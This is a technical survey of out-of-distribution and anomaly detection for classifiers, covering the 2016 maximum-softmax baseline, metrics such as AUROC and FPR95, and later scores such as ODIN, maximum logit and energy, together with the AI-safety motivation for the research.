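# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection benchmarks since the maximum-softmax-probability baseline

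## The detection task and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a single input to a machine-learning model falls outside the distribution of its training data. An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data. It is OOD when it comes from a different source or from a class absent from training, and papers differ on which of the two they mean. Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its training classes. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model trained to recognise certain skin lesions that is then used in a clinic and receives an image of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. Without OOD detection, the model would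 still classify the image as one of the lesions it was trained on.

Statistics has an older version of the problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample", and notes that "markedly" calls for a measure of distance and a cut-off. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name "OOD detection" to 2017, just after *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple detector as a baseline for later work.

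### From logits to a detector

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. For each photograph it computes one raw number per class, the logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(cat) = exp(z_cat) / (exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog))

The denominator has one term for each class. If the cat logit is 4 and the dog logit is 1, then exp(4) is about 54.6, exp(1) is about 2.7, and the probability of "cat" is 54.6/57.3, or 95%. The probabilities of cat and dog must add up to one, which leaves none for "neither". Only the gap between the logits matters, so logits of 1 and −2 also give 95%. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest change in a logit changes the probability a good deal. Widening the gap from 3 to 5 raises the probability from 95% to 99.3%.

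*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite for image classifiers, defines a detector as a rule that calls an input x OOD if its score S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and ID otherwise. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, with its sign reversed so that low confidence gives a high OOD score. With a confidence cut-off of 0.90, the photograph above is classified as ID, while one with logits of 1 and 0, whose top probability is 0.73, is sent to a human or rejected. Other papers give familiar inputs high scores instead, which only reverses the inequality.

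### Four inputs, four tasks

Several related tasks use the same methods but differ in which inputs a detector should flag. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives a photograph of an airplane, a cartoon of a cat, a photograph of a cat taken through a scratched lens, and a clear photograph of a cat that looks rather like a dog.

| Input | OOD detection (usual sense) and open-set recognition | Anomaly detection, if "normal" means clear photographs of cats and dogs | Failure detection |
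|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Flag | Flag | Flag: either answer is wrong |
| Cartoon cat | Keep | Flag | Flag only if the classifier outputs "dog" |
| Cat through a scratched lens | Keep | Flag | Flag only if the classifier outputs "dog" |
| Ambiguous cat | Keep | Keep | Flag only if the classifier outputs "dog" |

In open-set recognition, a classifier must label the known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. OOD detection has the same goal in most image work. The two differ by convention in where the unknown examples come from. Open-set papers usually split one dataset by class, for instance training on six of the ten handwritten digits and testing on all ten, whereas OOD papers take their outliers from other datasets. Yang, Zhou and colleagues add that open-set work discourages extra training data and so excludes outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unconfident on known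 outliers. Zhang and colleagues regard the goals as essentially the same and complain that the two names have led researchers to develop and compare methods separately.

Anomaly detection starts from a collection of normal examples, usually without class labels, and looks for whatever deviates from it. It does not need to tell cats from dogs within that collection. What counts as an anomaly depends on what counts as normal, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues separate sensory anomalies, such as a scratch, from semantic ones, such as an airplane among cats and dogs. In their example, the designer of a "not-hotdog detector" may assume that nobody will show it a sketch. Surveys draw the boundaries of the task differently. Salehi and colleagues use "anomaly detection" only when the training data has not been cleaned and may contain a few anomalies, and "novelty detection" when all the training examples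 are normal.

Failure detection, also called misclassification detection, aims to identify inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) define the target label as one when the predicted class differs from the true class and zero otherwise. The ambiguous cat is in-distribution, but a failure detector should still flag it if the classifier labels it a dog. The detector should not flag a cartoon cat that the classifier labels correctly.

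Not all papers use these terms the same way. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) calls OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and describes recent work in which an image counts as ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD if it does not. Under that definition, a misclassified image from the same source as the training data is OOD, so the same detector can score quite differently depending on which definition is used.

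### Semantic and covariate shift

The airplane is an example of semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class absent from training. The cartoon cat is an example of covariate shift, in which the look or style of the input changes but its correct label does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then runs at night. If x is the input and y is its label, covariate shift changes the distribution P(x) but not P(y|x), while under semantic shift the training and test labels do not overlap.

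Semantic shift requires new classes, so defining it as any change in P(y), as some papers do, is too loose. An animal shelter that takes in more dogs in winter changes P(y) without taking in any new species. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers into one detector, adds the condition that new classes appear. It also states the usual convention that covariate-shifted inputs count as ID, because the classifier should be able to handle them.

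The convention suits a pet classifier, but not every application. Yang, Zhou and colleagues describe OOD detection more broadly, as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A hospital may want a diagnostic model to decline any scan that differs in any way from its training images, even if the disease is familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also asks designers to choose deliberately between detecting a shift and coping with it, and suggests that a model that copes with mild covariate shift would be better for many real uses.

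Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a fox does for the cat-and-dog classifier, while far-OOD inputs, such as a house number, plainly do not. Papers separate the two by different criteria. *COOkeD* calls a dataset near when it differs from the ID data only by semantic shift, and far when there is also covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues group datasets by image content for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so there they group datasets by how well existing detectors perform. This is workable, but it makes it true by construction that detectors do better on far-OOD data. Jaeger and colleagues object to the word "near" because a cartoon cat or a new breed of cat is closer to the training data than any fox, and standard OOD tests leave such inputs out.

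### A formal definition, and what it leaves open

Zhang and colleagues found that earlier papers, including the founding ones, never formally defined OOD, and they supplied a definition. It compares two distributions over pairs of input and label. The second distribution is OOD with respect to the first if, for any share below 100%, such as 99.9%, some region of possible pairs holds more than that share of the second and a vanishingly small share of the first. In other words, the two do not overlap. In their example, the chance that a car and the label "car" appear together in a dataset of labelled animals is zero.

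The definition can be applied only after someone has decided what the first distribution covers. If it covers only clear photographs of cats and dogs, cartoons of cats lie where it has no mass and count as OOD, but they don't if it covers pictures of cats and dogs in general. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID because their labels are still known ones. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the formula alone.

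Nobody can measure the density of all photographs, so benchmark builders compare lists of classes instead, and the boundaries of those classes are vague. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". It may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is a new class according to the list, but one could equally call it a covariate-shifted member of the animal class.

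Zhang and colleagues also define an objective, open space risk, which is the OOD fraction of the probability mass that a detector accepts as ID. Used alone, it would reward excessive caution, because a detector can reduce the risk to zero by accepting only the few inputs it scores as most likely to be ID, while rejecting nearly all other ID inputs. Papers mostly report other measures.

### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

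Suppose a classifier gives four ID inputs top probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, so moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error can increase the other.

AUROC, the most common summary, doesn't require choosing a threshold. With one class labelled "positive", moving the threshold traces a curve of the true positive rate (the share of positives that the detector catches) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives that it wrongly counts as positive). AUROC is the area under this curve, which equals the probability that the detector ranks a random ID input and a random OOD input in the right order. In the example there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The ID input at 0.99 outranks all four outliers, those at 0.95 and 0.90 outrank three each, and the one at 0.60 outranks two. Twelve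 of the 16 pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel observe that swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every comparison unchanged, so the choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC.

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of inputs counted as positive that really are positive) against recall (another name for the true positive rate). AUPR does depend on which class is treated as positive. When computed by averaging the precision at each correctly detected positive, it is 77% in the example with ID as positive and 83% with OOD as positive. It also depends on the ratio of ID inputs to outliers. Copying each ID input ten times, which gives 40 ID inputs and four outliers, leaves AUROC at 75% but lowers the AUPR for outliers from 83% to 59%. For this reason *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detection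 in graph data, warns that AUROC can look too favourable when outliers are rare and reports AUPR beside it.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positive class; lower is better. For the same detector and data, its value can change with which class is treated as positive. With four inputs per class, catching 95% means catching all four. If ID is the positive class, the threshold must drop to 0.60 to keep every ID input, which also lets through two of the four outliers, those at 0.97 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 50%. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold must rise above 0.97 to catch every outlier, which also flags three of the four ID inputs, so FPR95 is 75%. A results table would report either figure under the same column heading.

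Papers use both versions of FPR95. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) names them FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD, after the positive class, and finds that studies that cite one another switch between them without explanation. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers never state which they use. Papers from 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* treats ID as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID. *MorphSNN* reports the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD, as OpenOOD v1.5 does. An FPR95 copied from one paper into another's comparison table may therefore measure a different error from the other values in the table.

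A working detector has to use a single threshold, and a benchmark figure can hide how it performs there. Many evaluations pair the ID data with one outlier set at a time, and when OOD is the positive class, FPR95 uses a new threshold for each pair. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead fixed one threshold for a CIFAR-10 classifier with ODIN, a detector that adjusts the softmax before taking its maximum. They set it so that ODIN wrongly flagged 5% of ID images. At that threshold, ODIN missed 4% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, and 51% of those from SVHN, a set of house numbers. Its AUROC on SVHN was nevertheless 90%.

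Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the two error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. A wider gap between ID and OOD scores gives a lower, and so better, AUTC. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has a better AUROC than SNGP (99.1% against 97.4%) but a worse AUTC (33.6% against 26.4%). This reversal calls for some caution because, as they concede, stretching a detector's scores without reordering them changes its AUTC, even though the same trade-offs between missed outliers and false alarms remain available. It is easier to defend their advice to set the threshold on ID data, or on outliers kept out of the test, and to keep it fixed across all outlier sets. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on agents that act over time, found that in its harder cases different detectors did best on AUROC, FPR95 and the delay before an alarm.

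## The 2016 softmax baseline and the research programme it began

Hendrycks and Gimpel worried that classifiers "fail silently" by returning wrong answers with high confidence. Their example was a medical model that confidently diagnoses difficult cases it should have referred to a person. Their baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), needs only a trained classifier, and they tested it on failure detection and OOD detection. They presented the work as a poster at ICLR in 2017.

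### Experiments in vision, text and speech

For vision, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The MSP ranked correctly classified test images above misclassified ones with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The AUROC fell as the classifiers' error rates rose, from 1.7% on MNIST to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 20.7% on CIFAR-100. The 93% on CIFAR-10 makes the detector look better than it is, because errors there are rare. With errors as the positive class, the AUPR was 43%, well above the 5% expected from random guessing but far below 100%.

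The outliers came mostly from existing datasets built for other purposes. The CIFAR classifiers were tested on photographs from SUN, a database of 397 kinds of scene. The digit classifier was tested on handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed characters from notMNIST, black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures and random noise.

The text experiments began with IMDB film reviews, which a simple classifier labelled positive or negative. Here the MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 82%, the lowest figure for error detection in the paper. The outliers were product reviews and snippets by professional film critics. For news and discussion topics, Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used some of a dataset's own classes as outliers. In 20 Newsgroups, for instance, they trained on 15 of the 20 topics and held out the other five. They also trained a tagger to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text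 and ran it on tweets and weblogs.

For speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel used TIMIT, a collection of English recordings, and a recogniser that outputs a sequence of speech sounds. They mixed the recordings with eight kinds of background noise, such as a restaurant or a train. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recogniser's errors more than doubled. They used Chinese speech as another outlier set. The recogniser outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most moments, which would hide any difference between familiar and unfamiliar sound, so they adjusted the baseline by removing the blank's logit before computing the softmax.

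| In-distribution data | Outliers | Mean top probability on outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST characters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 65% | 75% |
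| *Wall Street Journal* words | Words in tweets | 81% | 80% |
| *Wall Street Journal* words | Words in weblogs | 93% | 61% |
| TIMIT speech | TIMIT with background noise | 52–60% | 98–100% |
| TIMIT speech | Chinese speech | 64% | 85% |

The weblog result is not far above chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to weblogs being closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and they mark these examples as atypically close to the training data. But similarity to the training data doesn't explain every result. On Reuters news stories, where the outliers were again held-out topics from the same source, the AUROC was 92% with six training topics and 95% with 40.

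In these experiments, "out-of-distribution" covers both semantic and covariate shift. A scene photograph is a semantic shift from CIFAR-10 because it belongs to none of the dataset's classes. A word in a weblog is still a noun or a verb, and English speech in a noisy restaurant still consists of the same sounds. Under the convention that later image papers adopted, this text and speech are covariate-shifted and count as in-distribution (ID).

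Hendrycks and Gimpel also define the ID set inconsistently, counting only correctly classified test inputs in one passage and all test inputs in another. The AUPRs they list for random guessing, which equal the share of positives, suggest the narrower definition. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images, yet the ID share against Gaussian noise is 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. Excluding misclassified images, 5% of CIFAR-10 and 21% of CIFAR-100, would produce roughly that gap if both comparisons used the same number of noise images. It would also raise the AUROC somewhat, because misclassified images tend to have low top probabilities. These images can't be excluded in deployment, where the correct labels are unknown.

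### A misleading number that still ranks

When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise into the MNIST classifier, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. That figure can't be the probability that the prediction is correct, since the noise contains no digit. They explain that because the exponential in the softmax grows quickly, an unfamiliar input rarely produces an even spread of probability over the classes.

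The same noise gave an AUROC of 90%, because most digits scored even higher. For example, if digits typically get 99% and noise 91%, both scores suggest high confidence, but a cut-off of 95% separates them. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that softmax probabilities are "not directly useful as confidence estimates" but can still be used to detect many errors and outliers.

The right cut-off varies widely between classifiers. The CIFAR-100 classifier gave scene photographs an average top probability of 56%, while the digit classifier gave notMNIST characters an average of 92%. A cut-off of 75% would flag the average outlier in the CIFAR-100 test but accept the average outlier in the notMNIST test.

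Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that uses all the class probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the softmax output is from a uniform distribution. Its AUROCs and AUPRs closely followed those of the MSP, so using only the top class's probability seems to have made little difference to detection performance.

### Detection by reconstruction

The paper's other method was meant to show that the baseline could be beaten. Hendrycks and Gimpel attached a decoder to a classifier, adding layers that reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal representation. They trained the classifier and decoder together on ID data and then froze them. The network computes the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. Finally, they trained more layers, the "abnormality module", on clean and deliberately distorted examples to output a score between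 0 and 1 for how normal an input is.

According to Salehi and colleagues, reconstruction methods usually assume that a network that has learned to rebuild only normal inputs will rebuild abnormal ones badly. They warn that this often fails. Even an otherwise perfect reconstruction has a large error if it is shifted by one pixel.

For speech, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained the module on TIMIT recordings with white, pink and brown noise (artificial hisses and rumbles) and tested it on the real background noises and on Chinese speech. The average AUROC rose from 80% with the MSP to 97% with the module. With restaurant noise, it rose from 68% to 95%. On MNIST, where they trained the module on blurred, rotated and noisy digits, the average rose from 93% to 100%, and the AUROC for notMNIST rose from 87% to 100%. The perfect score on Gaussian noise is weaker evidence, since the module had been trained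 on digits with Gaussian noise added.

The speech figures for the MSP are lower than in the earlier table because this was a different network. It classified short slices of sound one at a time, and noise barely affected it, raising its error rate from 29.7% on the clean test data to 30.4% on distorted speech. The softmax output therefore changed little, which left the MSP little to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel think it may matter in practice to know that an input is unfamiliar even when the model still classifies it well. An operator who cares only about wrong answers could reasonably call most detections of such inputs false alarms.

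The gains were large, but they came from small networks on two datasets. The abnormality module also required extra training and a supply of artificial outliers, neither of which the baseline needed. This difference helps to explain why later papers kept comparing their methods with the MSP, while the abnormality module is much less well known.

### A template for later papers

Hendrycks and Gimpel listed "standard tasks and evaluation metrics" among their contributions and invited others to improve on their baseline. Researchers who follow their setup take a classifier trained on one public dataset, use other public datasets as outliers, report AUROC and AUPR, and compare a new score with the MSP, all without collecting or labelling new data. Hendrycks and Gimpel advised researchers to compute the MSP from their own classifiers, because tying the comparison to the networks of 2016 would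 be "needless" as systems evolved. They also asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy, since a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for error detection when errors are the positive class.

Their suggestions for better detectors included measuring how far an input lies from other examples of its predicted class and looking for unusual patterns in the activations of successive layers. Researchers later developed detectors based on each idea. Salehi and colleagues' table of notable methods lists nine for OOD detection from 2016 to 2021, including the MSP. Two of the other eight still use the MSP as their score and change only the training, and ODIN uses an adjusted version of it.

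Hendrycks and Gimpel also recommended testing on MNIST, CIFAR, IMDB and tweets together, because results from vision alone "may not transfer well", but this advice had less effect. In the table by Salehi and colleagues, only the MSP and outlier exposure have the keyword "various data domains". Keywords are a crude guide, but these are consistent with a literature that came to focus mainly on images.

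Hendrycks's later advice on benchmarks suggests a reason. In 2022 he and Thomas Woodside drafted *Devising ML Metrics* for the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation he directs. They recommend publishing a benchmark with a trivial baseline and a modified method that beats it, as the 2016 paper did. They also warn against combining several kinds of data, since few researchers have the skills for all of them, and against tasks on which scores already reach 90%, since researchers will assume little remains to be done. The 2016 tests covered vision, text and speech, and many of the baseline's AUROCs were above 90%. By that advice, researchers would be likely to take up one part of the 2016 work and look for harder outliers.

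Some of the harder tests came from Hendrycks's collaborators. Basart's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), describes ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes that ordinary ImageNet classifiers never see in training, and a driving simulator with anomalous objects on the road. It also presents a new baseline, the maximum logit. A classifier with hundreds of classes, many of them alike, tends to divide its probability among several similar ones, so an ordinary photograph can get a low MSP. The maximum logit did better than MSP in Basart's large-scale tests.

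### The safety motive

Hendrycks and Gimpel justified the work partly by its value for AI safety, twice citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. The agenda discusses systems that meet conditions unlike those they were trained in. For example, a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident, as some of the agenda's authors had observed. Amodei and colleagues want systems that can detect when their training has not prepared them for a situation, and they name anomaly detection among the fields that might help. Hendrycks and Gimpel's TIMIT experiments with background noise come close to testing the speech example directly. The MSP detected the noise almost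 perfectly with one network but much less reliably with the other.

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) broadened the argument for anomaly detection in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They compare future AI systems to nuclear power plants and air traffic control, whose operators depend on early warnings. A useful detector must catch most hazards and raise few false alarms, because people stop responding to constant alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people who misuse AI to try unfamiliar methods, since familiar ones are easier to spot. A detector that flags such methods could trigger a fail-safe and refer the case to a person.

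Alongside the technical case, Hendrycks argued that benchmarks help get such research done. The argument starts from the claim that measurable goals direct effort in machine learning, which *Devising ML Metrics* states as "Metrics drive the ML field". On this view, a benchmark turns a vague concern into a number that other researchers can compete to improve. The test set should be large enough to reveal a gain of one percentage point, the metric should be familiar, and the software should be easy to use, because a benchmark that lacks any of these may go unused.

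The argument also assumes that safety needs a very large workforce. In a comment on the 2021 paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks calls for thousands of researchers and hopes that more than a third of the machine-learning community will eventually work on safety. He expects progress to come from many small improvements, too many for a handful of committed people to produce. He doubts that philosophical arguments about advanced AI would recruit enough people, and prefers to attract them with interesting problems and professional prestige. He says the paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and left the risk of human extinction mostly implicit for the same reason.

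Finally, the work these recruits do on current problems has to reduce later risks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a larger community would make safety methods cheaper, so companies under competitive pressure would be more willing to adopt them. Regulators could also demand more if ready-made solutions existed.

The claim that benchmarks attract effort is well supported. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts much of the case against benchmarks, including their social biases and reliance on poorly rewarded labelling work, but calls their success in driving progress an "undeniable fact" and points to ImageNet's part in the deep-learning boom of the 2010s. It is harder to show that this effort goes to the problems that matter for safety. *Devising ML Metrics* concedes that researchers can exploit a benchmark's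 quirks and that solving a benchmark does not mean solving the underlying problem. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, documents many failures and urges builders to connect what they measure with real-world risks. A further objection is that scores on safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, but this can only be judged against the results.

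*Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) collects several objections to anomaly detection. Critics argue that detecting a rogue system is useless once nobody can stop it, and that detecting a model's deception does not make the model honest. They also argue that the research may be unnecessary, since more intelligent models might detect anomalies easily anyway. Woodside and Hendrycks doubt this, because even a superintelligence would struggle to notice every rare disaster the moment it began, and earlier warning would still be useful.

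In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues gave anomaly detection the top rating for tractability, which they defined as "obvious low-hanging fruit" for a large research effort. A year later Woodside and Hendrycks lowered the rating by one grade, to steady progress. They called detecting anomalies in images one of the hardest problems in image understanding, and thought it was progressing even more slowly than work on defending models against adversarial inputs, perhaps because fewer people worked on it.

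### How the literature grew

Hendrycks and Gimpel called out-of-distribution detection "underexplored" in 2016. According to Woodside and Hendrycks, years of community building had brought many researchers into the area by 2022. Its most cited paper still had only somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while a paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000.

Counts of publications differ enormously. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) reports that a simple search of papers at NeurIPS, another leading conference, found eight on outlier or anomaly detection among 2,344 in 2021 and 14 among 2,672 in 2022, a rise from 0.3% to 0.5%. *GradPCA* (2025), which proposes a new detector, reports more than 15,000 publications since 2021 that refer to "OOD detection", abbreviated or in full. That count includes any paper that uses the phrase once in passing, while the meta-survey notes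 that its NeurIPS search would miss papers that use the term "out-of-distribution detection" instead. The two figures are therefore compatible, and neither measures how many researchers work mainly on the problem.

The counts suggest that the recruiting worked to some extent, but they don't show how many people came for safety and how many wanted a tractable problem with public data. Under Hendrycks's strategy, this difference in motive would not matter as long as the work is useful. A fairer test is whether engineers use the methods in deployed systems with a tolerable rate of false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for detectors that work in settings such as intrusion detection, malware and biosafety, and they listed making adoption cheaper among the community's tasks.

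The methods should also work on new kinds of model. Early evidence comes from vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) lists 13 papers on OOD detection with such models at leading venues up to June 2024: one from 2021, two from 2022, five from 2023 and five from the first half of 2024. Researchers were clearly studying the problem in the new models, but a count of papers doesn't establish whether detectors built for ordinary classifiers still worked there.

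## How later detectors score an input

Most detectors published since 2016 keep the baseline's procedure but replace the MSP with another score. Post-hoc detectors compute this score from a classifier that is already trained. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by the access to the classifier they need. Black-box detectors use only the classifier's outputs, grey-box detectors also use gradients with respect to the input, and white-box detectors use the network's inner layers. A customer who uses a classifier through an online service may see only its outputs, and so can't use many of the detectors below.

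In the formulas that follow, z_1 to z_K are the logits for K classes. A high score means a familiar input unless stated otherwise.

### ODIN: temperature and perturbation

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN, which modifies the MSP in two ways. It divides every logit by a temperature T before computing the softmax:

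S(x) = max_i exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

An ordinary softmax has T = 1, while ODIN may use a T of 1,000. ODIN also alters the image slightly. The gradient of log S shows, for each pixel, whether a higher value would raise or lower the probability of the top class. ODIN moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x))

It then runs the classifier again on x̃ and uses the new value of S as the score.

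A high temperature helps even though it brings all the probabilities close to 1/K. Liang and colleagues approximate the softmax for large T and find that the score depends mainly on the gaps between the top logit and the others. A larger average gap raises the score, and ID images tend to have larger average gaps. Uneven gaps lower the score, but ID images tend to have those too, because some classes resemble each other and others don't. A high temperature removes most of the penalty for unevenness.

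For example, suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a photograph of a dog logits of 4, 3.5 and 0, and gives an outlier logits of 2, 0 and 0. The dog should score higher, but at temperature T = 1 it scores 0.62 and the outlier scores 0.79. At T = 10 the order is correct, with the dog at 0.381 and the outlier at 0.379. The difference is tiny, but a threshold can still separate them.

To a first approximation, the perturbation raises log S by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have larger gradients than outliers with the same softmax score, so the perturbation raises the ID images' scores more. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse. According to Salehi and colleagues, temperature generally improves the separation more than perturbation does.

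ODIN's gains over the MSP varied widely across networks and datasets. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers. At the threshold that kept 95% of ID images, the share of outliers accepted as ID fell from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. With a Wide ResNet, it fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. In a harder test, they trained a DenseNet on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as outliers. ODIN accepted 81.1% of the outliers, compared with 84.1% for the MSP.

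In these experiments, Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on images from the outlier datasets used to test it. They held out 1,000 images from each dataset and used them to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. They report that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant, but the designer of a working system may have no suitable outliers. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) searches for ε without using outliers.

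### Maximum logit and energy

Changing the softmax temperature cannot separate two inputs whose logits differ by the same constant in every class, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. For example, logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) give the same probabilities at any temperature, since the top logit exceeds each of the others by 2 in both cases.

| Score | Logits (2, 0, 0) | Logits (12, 10, 10) |
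|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| MSP at T = 10 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 12 |
| Log-sum-exp (negative energy) | 2.24 | 12.24 |

The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp of the logits keep the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. They can therefore separate two inputs with the same softmax probabilities but different logit levels. This helps detection only if familiar inputs usually have higher logits.

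In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed scoring an input by its maximum logit, max_i z_i, for classifiers with many similar classes. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC was 76% with the MSP and 86% with the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the averages were nearly equal, at 90.1% and 90.2%. The maximum logit did worse than the MSP, with an AUROC of 79% rather than 89%, when an ImageNet classifier was tested on noise in which every pixel takes one of two extreme values.

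The maximum logit also suits classifiers that give one image several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". These classifiers compute a separate probability for each class, so the probabilities don't have to add up to one and the MSP doesn't naturally apply. On MS-COCO, a set of photographs that often contain several labelled objects, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of 90%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits. They define the energy of an input as

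E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i)

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detection score is −E(x), the log-sum-exp in the table. The formula can include a temperature, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made detection worse.

The energy explains what the MSP loses. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log MSP = max_i z_i − log Σ_i exp(z_i)

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the same classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

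Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". This is true by definition in an energy-based model, whose density is proportional to exp(−E(x)), but an ordinary classifier doesn't learn such a density. Its training loss is −log of the probability it gives the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.24 for logits of either (2, 0, 0) or (12, 10, 10), so the loss doesn't directly reward higher logits for familiar inputs. Any tendency for familiar inputs to get higher logits is a by-product of training, and only experiments can show how reliable it is.

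On CIFAR-10, with a Wide ResNet and six outlier sets, replacing the maximum softmax probability with the energy score reduced the average share of outliers accepted as in-distribution (ID) from 51% to 33%, at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six sets, photographs of textures, the share accepted fell from 59% to 53%, but the AUROC also fell, from 88.5% to 85.2%, because the energy score was worse at other thresholds.

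Energy can also fail to separate confident predictions from undecided ones. The negative energy is 3.10 for logits of (2, 2, 2) and 3.09 for logits of (3, 0, 0), although their MSPs are 0.33 and 0.91. Negative energy is the log-sum-exp of the logits, which is close to the maximum logit when one class dominates and exceeds it by log K when all K classes tie. With 1,000 classes, log K is 6.9, so a tie can raise the score substantially.

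A recent detector, LogitGap, discards the level of the logits again. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it mainly on CLIP, a model that matches images with written class names. They observed that ID and OOD images often had similar average logits, but that ID images had a higher top logit and lower logits elsewhere. LogitGap averages the difference between the top logit and the others:

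S(x) = (1/(K−1)) Σ_j (z_top − z_j), summed over the other classes

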